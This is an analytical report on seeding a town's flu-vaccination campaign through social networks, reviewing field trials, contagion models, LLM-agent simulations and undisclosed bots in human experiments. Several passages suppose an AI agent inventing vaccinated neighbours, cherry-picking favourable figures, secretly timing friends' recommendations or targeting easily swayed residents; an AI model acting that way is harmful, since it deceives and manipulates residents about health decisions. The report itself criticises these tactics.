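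The vitamin result is less certain than its precise figures imply. The simple comparison treats every ticket as independent, though tickets in the same village share a shop and a circle of neighbors. When the analysis accounts for villages, nomination still has an advantage for the tickets that seeds handed out themselves, but with a wide margin of error, and it has no clear advantage for the second round of tickets. The design may also have limited the hubs, since everyone got four tickets no matter how many friends they had.

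The much larger trial by Airoldi and Christakis gives a better idea of how much nomination helps. They assigned each of 176 villages a share of households to counsel, using eight levels from none to all, and chose the households either at random or by nomination. They then measured 117 outcomes covering what villagers knew, believed and did. Nomination was detectably more efficient on 34 of them, where it achieved the same result with, on average, 7.4 percentage points fewer households. That average excludes the outcomes on which nomination had no clear advantage, so it probably overstates the benefit of nomination.

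Some households also missed many of their counseling visits. When Airoldi and Christakis counted a household as treated only if it had received at least 15 of the 22 visits, nomination was more efficient on 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.89 points. In a village of 100 households, that would mean counseling about 27 nominated households instead of 30 random ones. For the households that received no counseling, which were used to measure spillover, the saving was 1.47 points across 113 outcomes. Most of the benefit came when the researchers seeded 5% or 10% of a village, which is mildly encouraging for a town that can seed only a smaller share.

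Nomination has also worked in a city. Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Seeding Social Networks*, promoted iron-fortified salt among 2,491 women in 50 residential buildings in Mumbai. In some buildings they seeded 20% of the women at random, in others friends of random women, and in the rest pairs of a random woman and her friend. Both methods that used friends increased adoption. Seeding pairs is easy to organize, and the two women can encourage each other.

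Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016), in *Changing climates of conflict*, mapped the student networks of 56 American schools with 24,191 students but picked the seeds at random, in groups of 20 to 32. They encouraged the seeds to take a public stand against conflict among students. Over a year, disciplinary reports of student conflict fell by 30% compared with schools that had no program. The effect was stronger in schools where the random draw had picked more of the students who attract the most attention from their peers. Well-known seeds therefore did help here, perhaps because the program asked them to act publicly. The seeds knew they were trying to reduce conflict, and so did everyone who saw their posters.

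The trial that most resembles the town's plan gives weak evidence that peer leaders chosen by algorithm can help, and it does not establish that the algorithm chose better ones than a popularity count did. Wilder and colleagues, who used an AI to choose peer leaders among homeless youth, did not randomize their 713 participants individually, and many dropped out. Only the AI group did significantly better than the group without peer leaders, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the group whose leaders were the most popular youth.

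### Why the best-connected people can be poor seeds

A campaign to promote vitamins in Honduras did badly when it started with the most popular people, and Kim and colleagues suspected that this was because popular people know each other. A campaign that starts only with popular people may keep reaching the same circle and miss people at the edges of the village.

In *The Influence "Paradox"*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) studied the same villages and proposed a different explanation. They estimated how concentrated each village's ties were around a few people. Where the researchers had seeded hubs with chlorine, the more concentrated the ties were, the fewer villagers redeemed their tickets. For vitamins, the relationship was slightly positive, mainly because of one village.

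They also simulated networks of 100 people who had seven ties on average and adopted a behavior once 15% of their contacts had. When ties were placed at random, seeding the ten best-connected people eventually led everyone to adopt, but when ties were concentrated around a few hubs and those hubs were seeded, adoption stalled at slightly more than half. The change in network structure affected random seeding much less.

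Ruth's clients help explain why. They all know Ruth, but most have probably never met each other. If she gets a flu shot, they may all hear about it, but few will hear about it from anyone else, so those who need a second example will wait. Hsiao and Christakis call this a "wide but shallow spread." This explanation differs from the one Kim and colleagues proposed, because in the simulations hubs became less likely to know each other as ties became more concentrated.

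The field evidence for this comes from only 18 village networks, nine for each product, and the villages could have differed in other ways. Hsiao and Christakis also treat chlorine use as a high-threshold behavior partly because fewer people adopted it, but villagers may just have liked it less. In their simulations, hubs could keep an advantage over random seeds when thresholds were very low. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, namely that hubs are a risky choice when people hesitate over a behavior and a few residents have most of the town's social ties.

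Hubs may also be hard to recruit. Hsiao and Christakis cite several studies in which central people were slow to adopt anything new, possibly because more people were watching them. A campaign could instead look for willing people. *Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, a 2026 paper, contrasts choosing seeds for their network position with choosing people who have low thresholds and will adopt before their peers do. For flu shots, that might mean starting with residents who meant to get one last year and forgot. But an agent that searched for low thresholds could also produce a list of residents who give in easily, which the department should not want.

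### Adding seeds instead of drawing a map

A campaign may gain little from finding the ideal seeds if a few extra random ones would do as well. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) ask how many extra random seeds a campaign needs to match the best possible choice. Their simplest example is a star-shaped network, in which one person at the center knows everyone and the others know only that person. Each informed person has a 50% chance of passing the news to each contact, so seeding the center informs about half of the network. A single random seed is almost certainly someone other than the center and has a 50% chance of informing the center, so the expected reach is about a quarter of the network. With x random seeds, the center hears the news with probability 1 − (1/2)^x. Six random seeds are therefore expected to reach about 98% as many people as seeding the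 center would.

The same reasoning works in less artificial networks. Someone with hundreds of contacts is unlikely to be picked at random, but one of those contacts is likely to be picked and may then pass the news on. In simulations with a model of how news of microfinance spread through Indian villages, Akbarpour and colleagues found that 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones. Among Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones. Mapping networks is expensive by comparison. Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate of about $190,000 and more than eight months for 120 Indian villages.

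In the published version, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) show that in the independent cascade model, either a few more random seeds produce a larger spread than the optimal seeds, or even the optimal seeds do not spread anything very far. In the second case, the department would do better to spend its money on something other than word of mouth.

This argument does not extend to behaviors that people adopt only after seeing several others do so, as Akbarpour and colleagues point out. Six people scattered across a town may each tell a neighbor about the flu shot without any neighbor hearing about it twice. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) tested seeding with a new farming technique in 200 villages in Malawi and found that targeting central farmers helped it spread. The results fit a model in which many farmers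 need to learn from more than one person before they try something. So random seeding works well for spreading the news that the clinic is open on Saturday but may work poorly for persuading people who distrust the vaccine.

An AI agent can easily infer a map of the network from records, but it can also easily write to another hundred residents, which weakens the case for having a map. Nomination requires extra conversations, because somebody has to contact a random resident to learn a friend's name. If those conversations count against the budget of 200, the department can reach only 100 nominated seeds, and 200 random ones might well do better.

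### What the seeds should know

Choosing people for their position in a network is not manipulative if the campaign tells them that is why they were chosen. A seed who knows why the department picked her can judge its message, ask what it expects of her and say no. Recruiters in HIV prevention already work this way. *Empowering With PrEP (E-PrEP), a Peer-Led Social Media–Based Intervention*, the plan for a trial that promotes a drug that prevents HIV infection, describes how staff advertised for ten peer leaders with more than 500 friends or followers on Facebook or Instagram. Applicants had to be comfortable discussing sexual health with friends online, and a coordinator told them by phone that they would be participants in the study themselves. Because staff advertised the role, they did not have to search for people with large followings in secret.

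Being open with people need not hurt a campaign much either. In the trial by Wilder and colleagues, young people were more willing to name their contacts when they were told that a program would choose the leaders.

If the department does not tell Ruth why it picked her, its letter may still do well on the other three test questions. Leaving this out is a mild fault unless she would have refused had she known. It is much like a charity inviting a popular man to dinner without mentioning that it hopes to reach his friends. But a town running an ordinary campaign has less excuse for this than Kim and colleagues had in the vitamin trial. They did not tell the villagers how they had selected them either, but the villagers had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers withheld the method so that it would not affect the results.

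Inferring ties from data that people never offered raises a separate objection about privacy. A resident can object to it as an invasion of privacy even if the department never writes to her. Drawing a map of ties is not manipulation by itself, because it does not influence anyone. The map can lead to manipulation when the department has to explain its choice. If the department writes to Ruth that she knows a lot of people, she may ask how it found out. The answer might be that it used software to work out who her friends are from the town's online groups. If the department leaves this out because it expects her to be angry, it is relying on her ignorance to get her help.

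Nomination also uses information that Ruth did not provide, since a friend gave her name. But the friend knew what he was doing and could have refused, and the department learned one name instead of the whole town's friendships. That seems a much smaller intrusion, and the department can easily admit it in a letter.

An inferred map can also be wrong. Wilder and colleagues found that Facebook ties were a poor substitute for the relationships young people reported. Researchers in Chicago could see only some of the Facebook friendships among the young Black men they hoped to reach. In *Using Partially-Observed Facebook Networks to Develop a Peer-Based HIV Prevention Intervention*, they filled in the missing ties statistically and checked whether two standard algorithms still selected the same peer leaders. A department that uses an inferred map should run the same check. If the list of seeds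 changes when the ties are inferred differently, the department has invaded residents' privacy for little benefit.

### What seeding costs the seeds

Even a seed who agrees to help is doing work for the department, and that work may harm her. Ruth could lose a client who dislikes vaccines. In the influence maximization problem, a seed's value is the number of adoptions she adds, which doesn't account for a quarrel at the salon. An agent that considers only adoptions would have no reason to stop asking her to have one more conversation.

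Being a seed can also change someone's social life, possibly for the better. *The Co-Evolution of Network Structure and PrEP Adoption among a Large Cohort* followed peer leaders who promoted the same kind of HIV drug. Those who had attended the same small training workshop were more likely to become Facebook friends during the following year.

Wilder and colleagues paid their peer leaders, which is fair when the work takes time, but a seed's friends should be able to find out about the payment. The tickets in Honduras are a good example of openness, because a villager who received one could see at once that a program was behind the recommendation. The department could likewise give seeds cards with its name on them to hand out, and let seeds stop whenever they like without giving a reason.

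### People whom nobody names

Most campaigns that look for influential seeds will neglect people with few ties. Suppose a retired man lives alone and talks only to the woman who delivers his meals. The greedy algorithm will almost never choose him, because seeding him adds at most one adoption. Spillover is also unlikely to reach him through other people. Nomination misses him too, because nobody lists him as a friend. People like him are not rare. In the villages that Airoldi and Christakis mapped, households had from zero to 43 close connections. Random selection gives him the same chance as everyone else, which is a good argument for it even where it spreads a behavior less efficiently.

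Choosing people for efficiency can also favor those with other kinds of advantage. Airoldi and Christakis found that more-educated households spread the benefits of counseling more, on the 33 outcomes that counseling clearly improved in the households that received it. An agent that noticed such a pattern in the town would choose more of its first contacts from among educated residents, even if no one had asked it to.

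Leaving someone out is not manipulation, because the campaign has not influenced him. His complaint is about fairness, and it is strong when the campaign uses public money and he is old enough for flu to be dangerous. The department can address part of this complaint by giving some people's adoption more weight in the calculation. Kempe and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds with such weights. If the department counts each isolated older resident as three people, a seed who would reach two such residents scores 6 and ranks above a seed who would reach five other people.

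Weights help only people who appear in the algorithm's data. *Social networks and vaccination*, a 2026 article, recommends mapping networks partly to find clusters of people with low vaccination rates, so a map can help reach neglected people as well as popular ones. But the loneliest residents leave few traces in online groups, and an inferred map may omit them. The woman who delivers the meals knows where they live, and asking her to offer them a visit from a nurse would be simpler and less intrusive.

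### The town's 200 contacts

For the invented campaign, the evidence favors a modest plan without an inferred map of the social network. The department could pick 75 residents at random and invite each to take part with a friend of their choice, using 150 of its contacts on pairs like those in Mumbai. It could keep the other 50 for residents with few ties, and home-care nurses and meal services could ask them whether they would like a visit. In its letter to each friend, the department would explain that someone they know had suggested them and that it hoped they would talk to others about the shot. This choice of seeds is unlikely to meet the target. If purely random seeding would have produced 400 extra vaccinations, an improvement as large as the one for vitamins in Honduras would add about 50 more, and the town would still be over 1,000 short.

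## Using repeated exposure and social proof

Besides choosing its seeds well, the department could try to change how many vaccinated people a hesitant resident hears from. It could do this honestly or deceptively, and deception is usually cheaper.

### Why several people can persuade where one cannot

Hearing the same story from different people makes it less likely that one of them made it up, as Centola and Macy point out. They cite research on doctors who were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them.

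The credibility of repeated recommendations depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose Colin thinks there is a 50% chance that this year's flu shot is worth having, and that a friend is twice as likely to recommend it if it is worth having than if it isn't. One recommendation raises the odds to two to one, a second to four to one, and a third to eight to one, or about 89%. This works only if his friends formed their opinions separately. If all three are repeating the same leaflet, Colin has in effect heard one recommendation, and he should stay at two to one, or about 67%.

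Legitimacy works differently because it concerns what other people will think of him. On a building site where the crew jokes about vaccines, the first man to get a flu shot can expect some teasing, and the fifth can expect much less. It hardly matters whether the other four decided separately, because even if they all copied the foreman, they still wouldn't tease him.

For other behaviors, people need to coordinate. Three workers who go on strike achieve little and may lose their jobs, while three hundred may win. A worker deciding whether to join therefore cares how many people will actually take part.

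A false signal about what other people are doing does more damage when the benefit of acting depends on others acting too. A worker who strikes because he wrongly believes that three hundred others will join him could lose his livelihood. A resident who gets a flu shot because he was told about vaccinated neighbors who don't exist is still protected, but he has made a medical decision based on false evidence.

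### Measuring reinforcement

Repeated exposure raises adoption even in a simple contagion, so researchers who want to show reinforcement have to find a larger increase than independent exposures would produce. If one exposure persuades 1% of people, two independent exposures persuade 1.99%, and anything above that is reinforcement.

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) set up an online health community of 1,528 volunteers and decided who was connected to whom. Each volunteer had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and could not contact them directly. The behavior studied was registering for a health forum open only to participants, so people heard about it only through the study. Whenever someone registered, their buddies got an email inviting them to do the same. In half of the networks, many of a person's buddies were also each other's buddies,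 so the same people tended to get several emails. In the other half, Centola shuffled the ties at random.

Over six paired trials, an average of 54% of people registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email helped a little more. Further emails had no detectable effect, though few people received that many.

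Centola randomized the shape of the network but not the number of emails each person received. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, randomized the number of exposures in a mobile phone network of 48 million people. They encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a coupon for mobile data, so that some people had one friend with the offer and others had two. People got no automatic notice when a friend used the coupon, so they found out only if the friend told them.

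In a study of about 2.5 million people, Lee and colleagues found that having one friend who had redeemed a coupon raised a person's chance of redeeming one within a week by about 1 percentage point. Having two such friends raised it by about 6 points, roughly three times the 2 points expected from two independent exposures. The 6-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 4 to 8 points, but even the low end is well above 2. Friends also had more influence when they had many friends in common with the person.

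Reinforcement can also work for an unpopular cause. In *Complex Contagions in Charitable Donations*, Gao, Ghasemi and colleagues (2019) asked people for donations while controlling whether their peers gave and to which charity. They found signs of complex contagion and managed to direct donations to a charity that few would otherwise have chosen.

Strong reinforcement can still be hard to arrange. In the coupon trial, only 2.2% of the seeds' contacts knew both seeds in a pair. Suppose a pair has 1,000 contacts and both seeds redeem their coupons. About 10 of the 978 people who know one seed would follow, and about one of the 22 who know both. People who know both are six times as likely to follow, but there are too few of them to add many redemptions. Both seeds also have to redeem, and if each has a 10% chance of doing so, that happens only 1% of the time. Friends who join a flu campaign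 together probably share more than 2.2% of their contacts, but most of the people they know would likely still hear from only one of them.

### Whether close-knit groups help

Centola's result suggests that a campaign should concentrate on close-knit groups, such as a choir or a single street, where people will hear from several adopters. Researchers disagree about how widely this advice applies.

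*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that the advantage of clustering can disappear if people occasionally adopt a behavior after a single example. Suppose thousands of people stand in a circle. Each knows the two nearest people on either side and needs to see two of them adopt the behavior before doing the same. If two people next to each other adopt it, the people on either side of the pair know both of them, so the behavior spreads by one person in each direction at every step.

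If everyone swaps their ties to their second-nearest neighbors for ties to random people around the circle, the person to the left of the adopters knows only one of them, and the behavior almost certainly stops spreading. But if people sometimes adopt after one example, the row of adopters slowly grows. Once it is long enough, two of the random ties leading out of it will reach the same distant person, who then has two examples to follow. In a large enough network, the behavior spreads much faster this way than by going around the circle one person at a time.

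Eckles and colleagues also simulated how behaviors spread on hundreds of real social networks. Adding random ties sped up the spread more than adding ties between people who already had a friend in common. Their argument requires that most people who adopt a behavior stick with it, which is true of a flu shot because nobody can undo it.

In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Allison Wan, Riedl and Lazer explain that a campaign reaches fewer people through clustered ties than through random ones, but reaches the same people more often. In their example, everyone has six contacts, and three connected people adopt a behavior first. In the first step, the three can reach 14 others on a random network but only six on a clustered one, though more of those six hear from several adopters.

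To find out which effect is larger, Wan and colleagues simulated many combinations of two probabilities, the chance of adopting below the threshold and the higher chance of adopting above it. In at most 22% of the combinations, more people adopted in clustered networks than in random ones by a margin of at least 5% of the population. The 22% came from the conditions most favorable to clustering that they tried, in which each person had ten contacts, the threshold was two, and adopters influenced others for only one step. The margin was never that large unless reaching the threshold made people nearly twice as likely to adopt. Clustering helped most when almost nobody adopted below the threshold and almost everybody did above it.

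The 22% is a share of mathematical possibilities, so real behaviors could fall mostly inside or outside it. Wan and colleagues think most fall outside, because studies rarely find that reinforcement even doubles adoption. The coupon trial, which Riedl and Lazer also worked on, is an exception. Wan and colleagues suggest that Centola got such a clear result because his volunteers had few contacts and an adopter's influence probably did not last long, both of which favor clustering.

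A behavior can fail to spread even when reinforcement is strong. If everyone in town has ten contacts and adopters influence others only briefly, a behavior needs one example to persuade more than about 11% of people to keep spreading on a random network. At that rate, each new adopter persuades on average one of their nine other contacts. If the rate is much lower and reinforcement cannot make up the difference, the behavior dies out on either kind of network.

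The department can only choose whether to place its seeds close together or far apart, since it cannot rearrange the town's friendships. This research gives it little reason to put them all in one place. Grouping seeds makes the most sense for residents who would almost never act on a single example, which may be true of many of the Malawian farmers Beaman and colleagues studied.

### Committed minorities and tipping points

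A committed minority is a group that sticks to a new behavior no matter what others do. The tipping point is the size at which it can win over everyone else. In a 2018 experiment, Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli asked small online groups to agree on a name for a face in a photograph, and paid people when their choice matched their partner's. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began insisting on a different one. When the confederates made up about 25% of the group, they could usually get everyone to switch, but smaller minorities failed.

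The 25% figure does not apply to the town. Players in the naming game earned money only by matching each other, so they had good reason to switch once the new name seemed likely to win. Residents earn nothing by making the same choice about the flu shot as their neighbors. About 40% of the town's adults already get the shot, well over 25%, and the other 60% have not followed them.

The confederates also didn't actually prefer the name they pushed. That does little harm in a game about a photograph, but a department that recruited people to fake enthusiasm for a vaccine would deceive residents about what their neighbors think.

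In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar naming game with populations of language models. The models settled on shared names without central direction, and a committed minority could overturn an established name. The required size of the minority varied widely between models, which is another reason to doubt that any single percentage applies everywhere.

### Rehearsing on simulated people

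A department that uses an AI agent might want to test its campaign on simulated residents before trying it on real ones. Several 2026 studies examine how groups of language-model agents respond to their peers.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. Agents were more likely to share a post when more of their contacts had shared it, even if the proportion was the same. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini could use such measurements to predict how far a post would spread among 1,000 agents and how many agents had to share it initially for it to spread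 widely.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked agents whether they believed forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. For an agent to believe a plausible forecast, about three expert peers or more than nine unreliable ones had to support it. In groups of 30, belief reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. Once all the agents in a group believed a forecast, they kept believing it even after the researchers removed the agents whose unshakable belief had created the consensus.

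These studies may help predict how AI agents will influence each other, but they are weak evidence about people. Baumann and Starnini asked the same model the same question 200 times without letting it remember its earlier answers, which is impossible with a person. They also told it to act as a user who wanted to maximize engagement. Banerjee and Moghaddas could make an agent accept a claim after one endorsement, or reject it after ten, by changing the personality described in its instructions.

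Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested whether simulated people behave like real ones. They had eight language models act out 30 classic experiments and scored the results from −1 (every run went in the opposite direction from the original) to 1 (every run went in the same direction). The models averaged −0.15 on Centola's 2010 experiment, 0.15 on the one about committed minorities, and about 0.01 across all seven experiments on networks and communication.

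Knowing the research did not solve the problem. The best model scored 0.85 when Zheng and colleagues asked it to predict the direction of each result, but only 0.45 when it played the participants. The second score ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 depending on how its instructions were worded. Clustering helped Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents but more often hurt those of Zheng and colleagues, so a department that simulated its campaign this way could get either result.

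### The Facebook voting experiment

The best-known large test of social proof showed people mostly true information about their real friends. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues varied what 61 million Facebook users saw in their feeds. One group saw a reminder to vote and a button to report that they had voted. Most users saw the same reminder and button, along with pictures of friends who had clicked the button. A control group saw none of these.

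According to the summary in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025), the message with friends' pictures got more people to vote than the plain reminder did. It also affected friends of the people who saw it, and friends of those friends. When Shirani and Bayati repeated the experiment with simulated voters, the effects had the same direction but a different size.

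In the original experiment, the message with pictures raised verified turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. That is a lot of votes in a national election, but the same effect on the town's 6,000 unvaccinated adults would add about 24 vaccinations.

Facebook's message does fairly well on the four test questions. Users could see the appeal and who was making it, although Facebook did not tell them they were in an experiment. The friends pictured had clicked the button, though that doesn't prove they had voted. A friend's vote is a modest reason to vote, and anyone could ignore the message, since it did not name people who hadn't voted. It showed only friends who had clicked, but a row of people who say they voted is unlikely to convince anyone that all their friends did.

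### From true figures to invented adopters

Reinforcement works, which gives an agent a reason to fake it. In the coupon trial, a second friend who had redeemed a coupon raised a person's chance of redeeming one by about five percentage points. An agent that made a resident believe they had a second vaccinated friend might get part of that increase without persuading anyone else to get the shot. It probably wouldn't get all of it, because the most influential friends were those who shared many acquaintances with the person, and an invented friend shares none.

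But even a small anonymous signal can affect people. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported that adding one upvote to randomly chosen comments on a website made later readers more likely to upvote them. The extra vote took almost no effort to add, and readers couldn't tell that it came from the experimenters.

The department could use social proof in at least four ways.

| Tactic | Open? | True? | Relevant reasons? | Free to decline? |
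|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing true adoption figures | Yes, if signed | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, if nobody can identify individuals |
| Publishing only favorable figures | Partly, since readers can't see the selection | Each figure is, but the overall impression may be false | Somewhat | Yes |
| Timing several sincere friends to speak in one week | No, unless the person knows about the plan | Disputed | Depends on what the friends say | Doubtful |
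| Inventing adopters | No | No | No, since the evidence does not exist | Usually |

True figures are the easiest to defend, but they may not help. Telling residents that 40% of adults get a flu shot also tells them that 60% don't. The figure might encourage someone who thought only 20% did, and discourage someone who had guessed 70%. Other people's choices are only indirect evidence about whether a flu shot is worth having, so the department should give the medical reasons as well.

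The agent could avoid reporting the low town-wide average by searching for a higher figure. Suppose 71% of adults on Mill Street have had the shot, the highest share of any street in town, and the agent sends that figure to everyone. The figure is true, but people elsewhere may take it as typical. If they do, the message fails on truth because it creates a false belief about what other residents do. Sending it only to Mill Street residents would be fine. The department could check for the problem by asking some readers to guess the share for the whole town. If the message moves their guesses away from 40%, it has misled them. A simpler safeguard is to decide which figures to publish before seeing them, then publish them all.

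It is harder to judge a plan that times recommendations from several friends to come close together. Suppose the agent again gets Ruth and four other people Colin knows to recommend the flu shot in the same week, and all five are sincere. The plan is not very open, and Colin can't easily decline.

People could reasonably disagree about whether the signal is true. A defender of the plan could say that all five recommendations are honest and that Colin should give them the same weight whether they come in one week or over a year. A critic could reply that Colin will also notice that they came close together, and may conclude that everyone in town has suddenly started talking about flu shots, when in fact the department asked five people to mention them.

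The critic has the stronger argument if the coincidence is what persuades Colin. The agent may also be selecting which friends he hears from. If it recruits five who liked the shot and ignores three who regretted it, Colin hears a biased sample of opinion, just as he would if he saw only the figure for Mill Street. That sample can mislead him even if all five friends are sincere.

It is also unclear how much the timing would help. Neither Centola nor Lee and colleagues tested whether people respond more to examples that come close together. In the model Wan and colleagues use, a person's exposures add up however far apart they are. A department that hides the schedule from Colin could therefore be giving up openness for little benefit. If it announced a flu week and publicly asked vaccinated residents to talk to their friends, Colin would know why the subject kept coming up.

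Inventing adopters has no comparable defense. It deceives residents, hides what the campaign is doing, and gives them a false reason to adopt. Automated accounts could make the problem larger by supplying many false adopters, but even one made-up neighbor in a signed letter would be a lie. A campaign that invents adopters can manipulate people even if it puts no pressure on them and leaves them free to decline.

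For the town, the best source of honest reinforcement is the 4,000 or so adults who already get the shot. A hesitant resident with ten contacts knows, on average, about four of these adults, but may not know they are vaccinated. The clinic could offer stickers to people who want them, and the department could hold a public flu week and publish every neighborhood's vaccination rate, including the low ones. The agent could help with all of this, but it should not choose which friends talk to Colin or keep recruiting more until he gives in. An announced week of conversation might do better than Facebook's single message, but closing the gap would require persuading over 1,000 people, more than 40 times the 24 estimated above.

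## Placing AI agents among people

Researchers have put bots into human groups to help people solve a shared problem or treat each other better. Some of these bots made no claims at all. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but the researchers often did not tell them that some of the other players were bots.

### Bots in a coloring game

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a coloring game in networks of 20. Each player chose green, orange or purple, and the group won when no two connected players had the same color. Players saw only their own color and their neighbors' colors. Everyone's bonus shrank as time passed, and nobody got one if the group didn't finish within five minutes.

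Groups often get stuck in this game even though everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ann and Bob are connected and both are orange. Each also has a green neighbor and a purple one. Whichever color either of them picks, they will clash with somebody, so neither has a reason to change. The group may be able to finish only if one of them briefly makes things worse.

In most sessions, three bots took the places of three people. A bot usually picked the color least common among its neighbors, but in some sessions it picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots had the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones. When bots in the best-connected positions picked at random 10% of the time, groups finished 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. The bots also reduced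 deadlocks between people who had no tie to a bot, because those people's neighbors began to play differently.

None of the other eight combinations did detectably better than people alone. Groups with randomly placed bots that played without randomness did worse, if anything, finishing only 9 of 20 games. One success among nine combinations could be luck, although an overall test also found real differences among the conditions. The experiment therefore supports a specific kind of bot in a specific position, and a campaign could easily choose the wrong kind.

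The players did not know bots were present. The paper's supplement describes a later test with 340 other people in which a letter B marked each bot. Those groups took somewhat longer, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The supplement also reports that players were less satisfied with neighbors who behaved randomly, so the bots that helped the group most were not the ones people liked best.

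### Bots that change who is connected

Players in the coloring game all want the same result. Vaccination, littering and online civility are harder, because people can benefit from others' efforts without making any themselves. Economists study this problem with public goods games. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) used a version in which a player who cooperates pays 5 cents for each neighbor, and each neighbor receives 10 cents. A player who defects pays nothing. If everyone cooperates, everyone gains, but each player would earn more in that round by defecting.

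Shirado and Christakis had groups of 16 people play 30 rounds, with eight groups in each condition. In most groups, each person also had a tie to one bot. Some bots offered their human neighbor an extra chance to make or cut a tie with another person, and the neighbor could decline.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
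| A change to a randomly chosen tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators mostly gave defectors more people to exploit. Cutting ties to defectors let cooperators form clusters in which they benefited from cooperating. Bots that made no offers and either always cooperated or copied their neighbor's last move did not stop the usual decline in cooperation.

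In eight more groups, a single bot with about as many ties as an average player also raised cooperation. It first looked for cooperators to connect with. It then offered them the chance to cut a tie to a defector or, if they had no such tie, to form one with another cooperator. Eventually more than half of its offers were of the second kind. As people came to cooperate without its help, it drifted to the edge of the network.

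Shirado and Christakis did not tell most of these players about the bots. In one condition, they labeled the bots and the bots' offers, and cutting ties to defectors still worked.

Shirado and Christakis acknowledge an uncomfortable side of the method by calling it a form of "decentralized ostracism." Someone who defected could lose neighbors because a bot had suggested that those neighbors cut ties. In a game, this costs the defector a few cents, but a health campaign that prompted residents to drop their unvaccinated friends would seriously harm people who decline vaccination.

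McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program that found a gentler approach. The program recommended ties to make or break, based on the whole network and each player's last choice, but did not play the game itself. It learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) in games with simulated players that the researchers had fitted to human data.

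The researchers then tested the AI agent with 13 human groups, which played the same kind of game for 15 rounds. In the final round, 77.7% of players cooperated, compared with 42.8% in groups whose ties never changed. In groups managed by a program that followed fixed rules for separating cooperators from defectors, based on Shirado and Christakis's bots, 61.2% cooperated. Cooperation fell over time under that program but had risen in the 2020 experiment, so the benefit of separating people may depend on details of the game.

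The trained program often recommended ties between defectors and cooperators in the early rounds, and recommended cutting more of these ties as the game went on. Defectors ended up with only a few neighbors, nearly all of them cooperators. On average, defectors never earned less than cooperators, so the program did not work by making defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest that players also cared about fairness or wanted to fit in.

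McKee and colleagues then wrote a short set of rules that imitated this pattern, and it worked about as well in 14 new groups. This matters for openness, because the rules are much easier for an organizer to explain to the people affected than a neural network is. Players had read detailed instructions and could reject any recommendation. The researchers add that communities should be able to steer, withdraw from or resist such systems.

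### How many bots a group needs

Shirado and Christakis chose the number of bots in their experiments in advance, while Fu and colleagues use mathematics to ask what number would be best. In their main example, every position in the network has k ties, and a cooperator gives up c units of payoff for each neighbor, who receives b units. From time to time, a person copies a neighbor, favoring those with higher payoffs. Bots occupy a randomly chosen share p of the positions and never change their behavior.

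The model has two main kinds of bot. A reciprocating bot gives a cooperator b − c, the same net gain as from a cooperating neighbor, and gives a defector nothing. A neutral bot gives nothing to anyone, and a cooperator loses nothing by interacting with it.

Without bots, cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run only if b is greater than ck. Suppose everyone has four ties, the benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.4. Then ck is 1.6, and the benefit falls short by 0.6. Reciprocating bots make up p(k − 1)b of the shortfall, which is 3p here, so they must occupy more than 20% of the positions. Neutral bots make up only p(k − 1)c, or 1.2p, so they must occupy more than 50%. Written as formulas for the minimum share, p*, the two results are:

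reciprocating bots: p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1) = (1.6 − 1) / 3 = 20%

neutral bots: p* = ((c/b)k − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1)) = 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%

These shares are of the whole network, including the bots, so a town of 10,000 people would need more than 2,500 reciprocating bots or more than 10,000 neutral ones.

A neutral bot, which does nothing, can still help cooperation by taking up a tie that a defector might otherwise have had. If neutral bots fill half the positions, a person with four ties has on average two human neighbors. Cooperation survives more easily when people have few neighbors, because each cooperator has fewer people to help and fewer who can take advantage of them.

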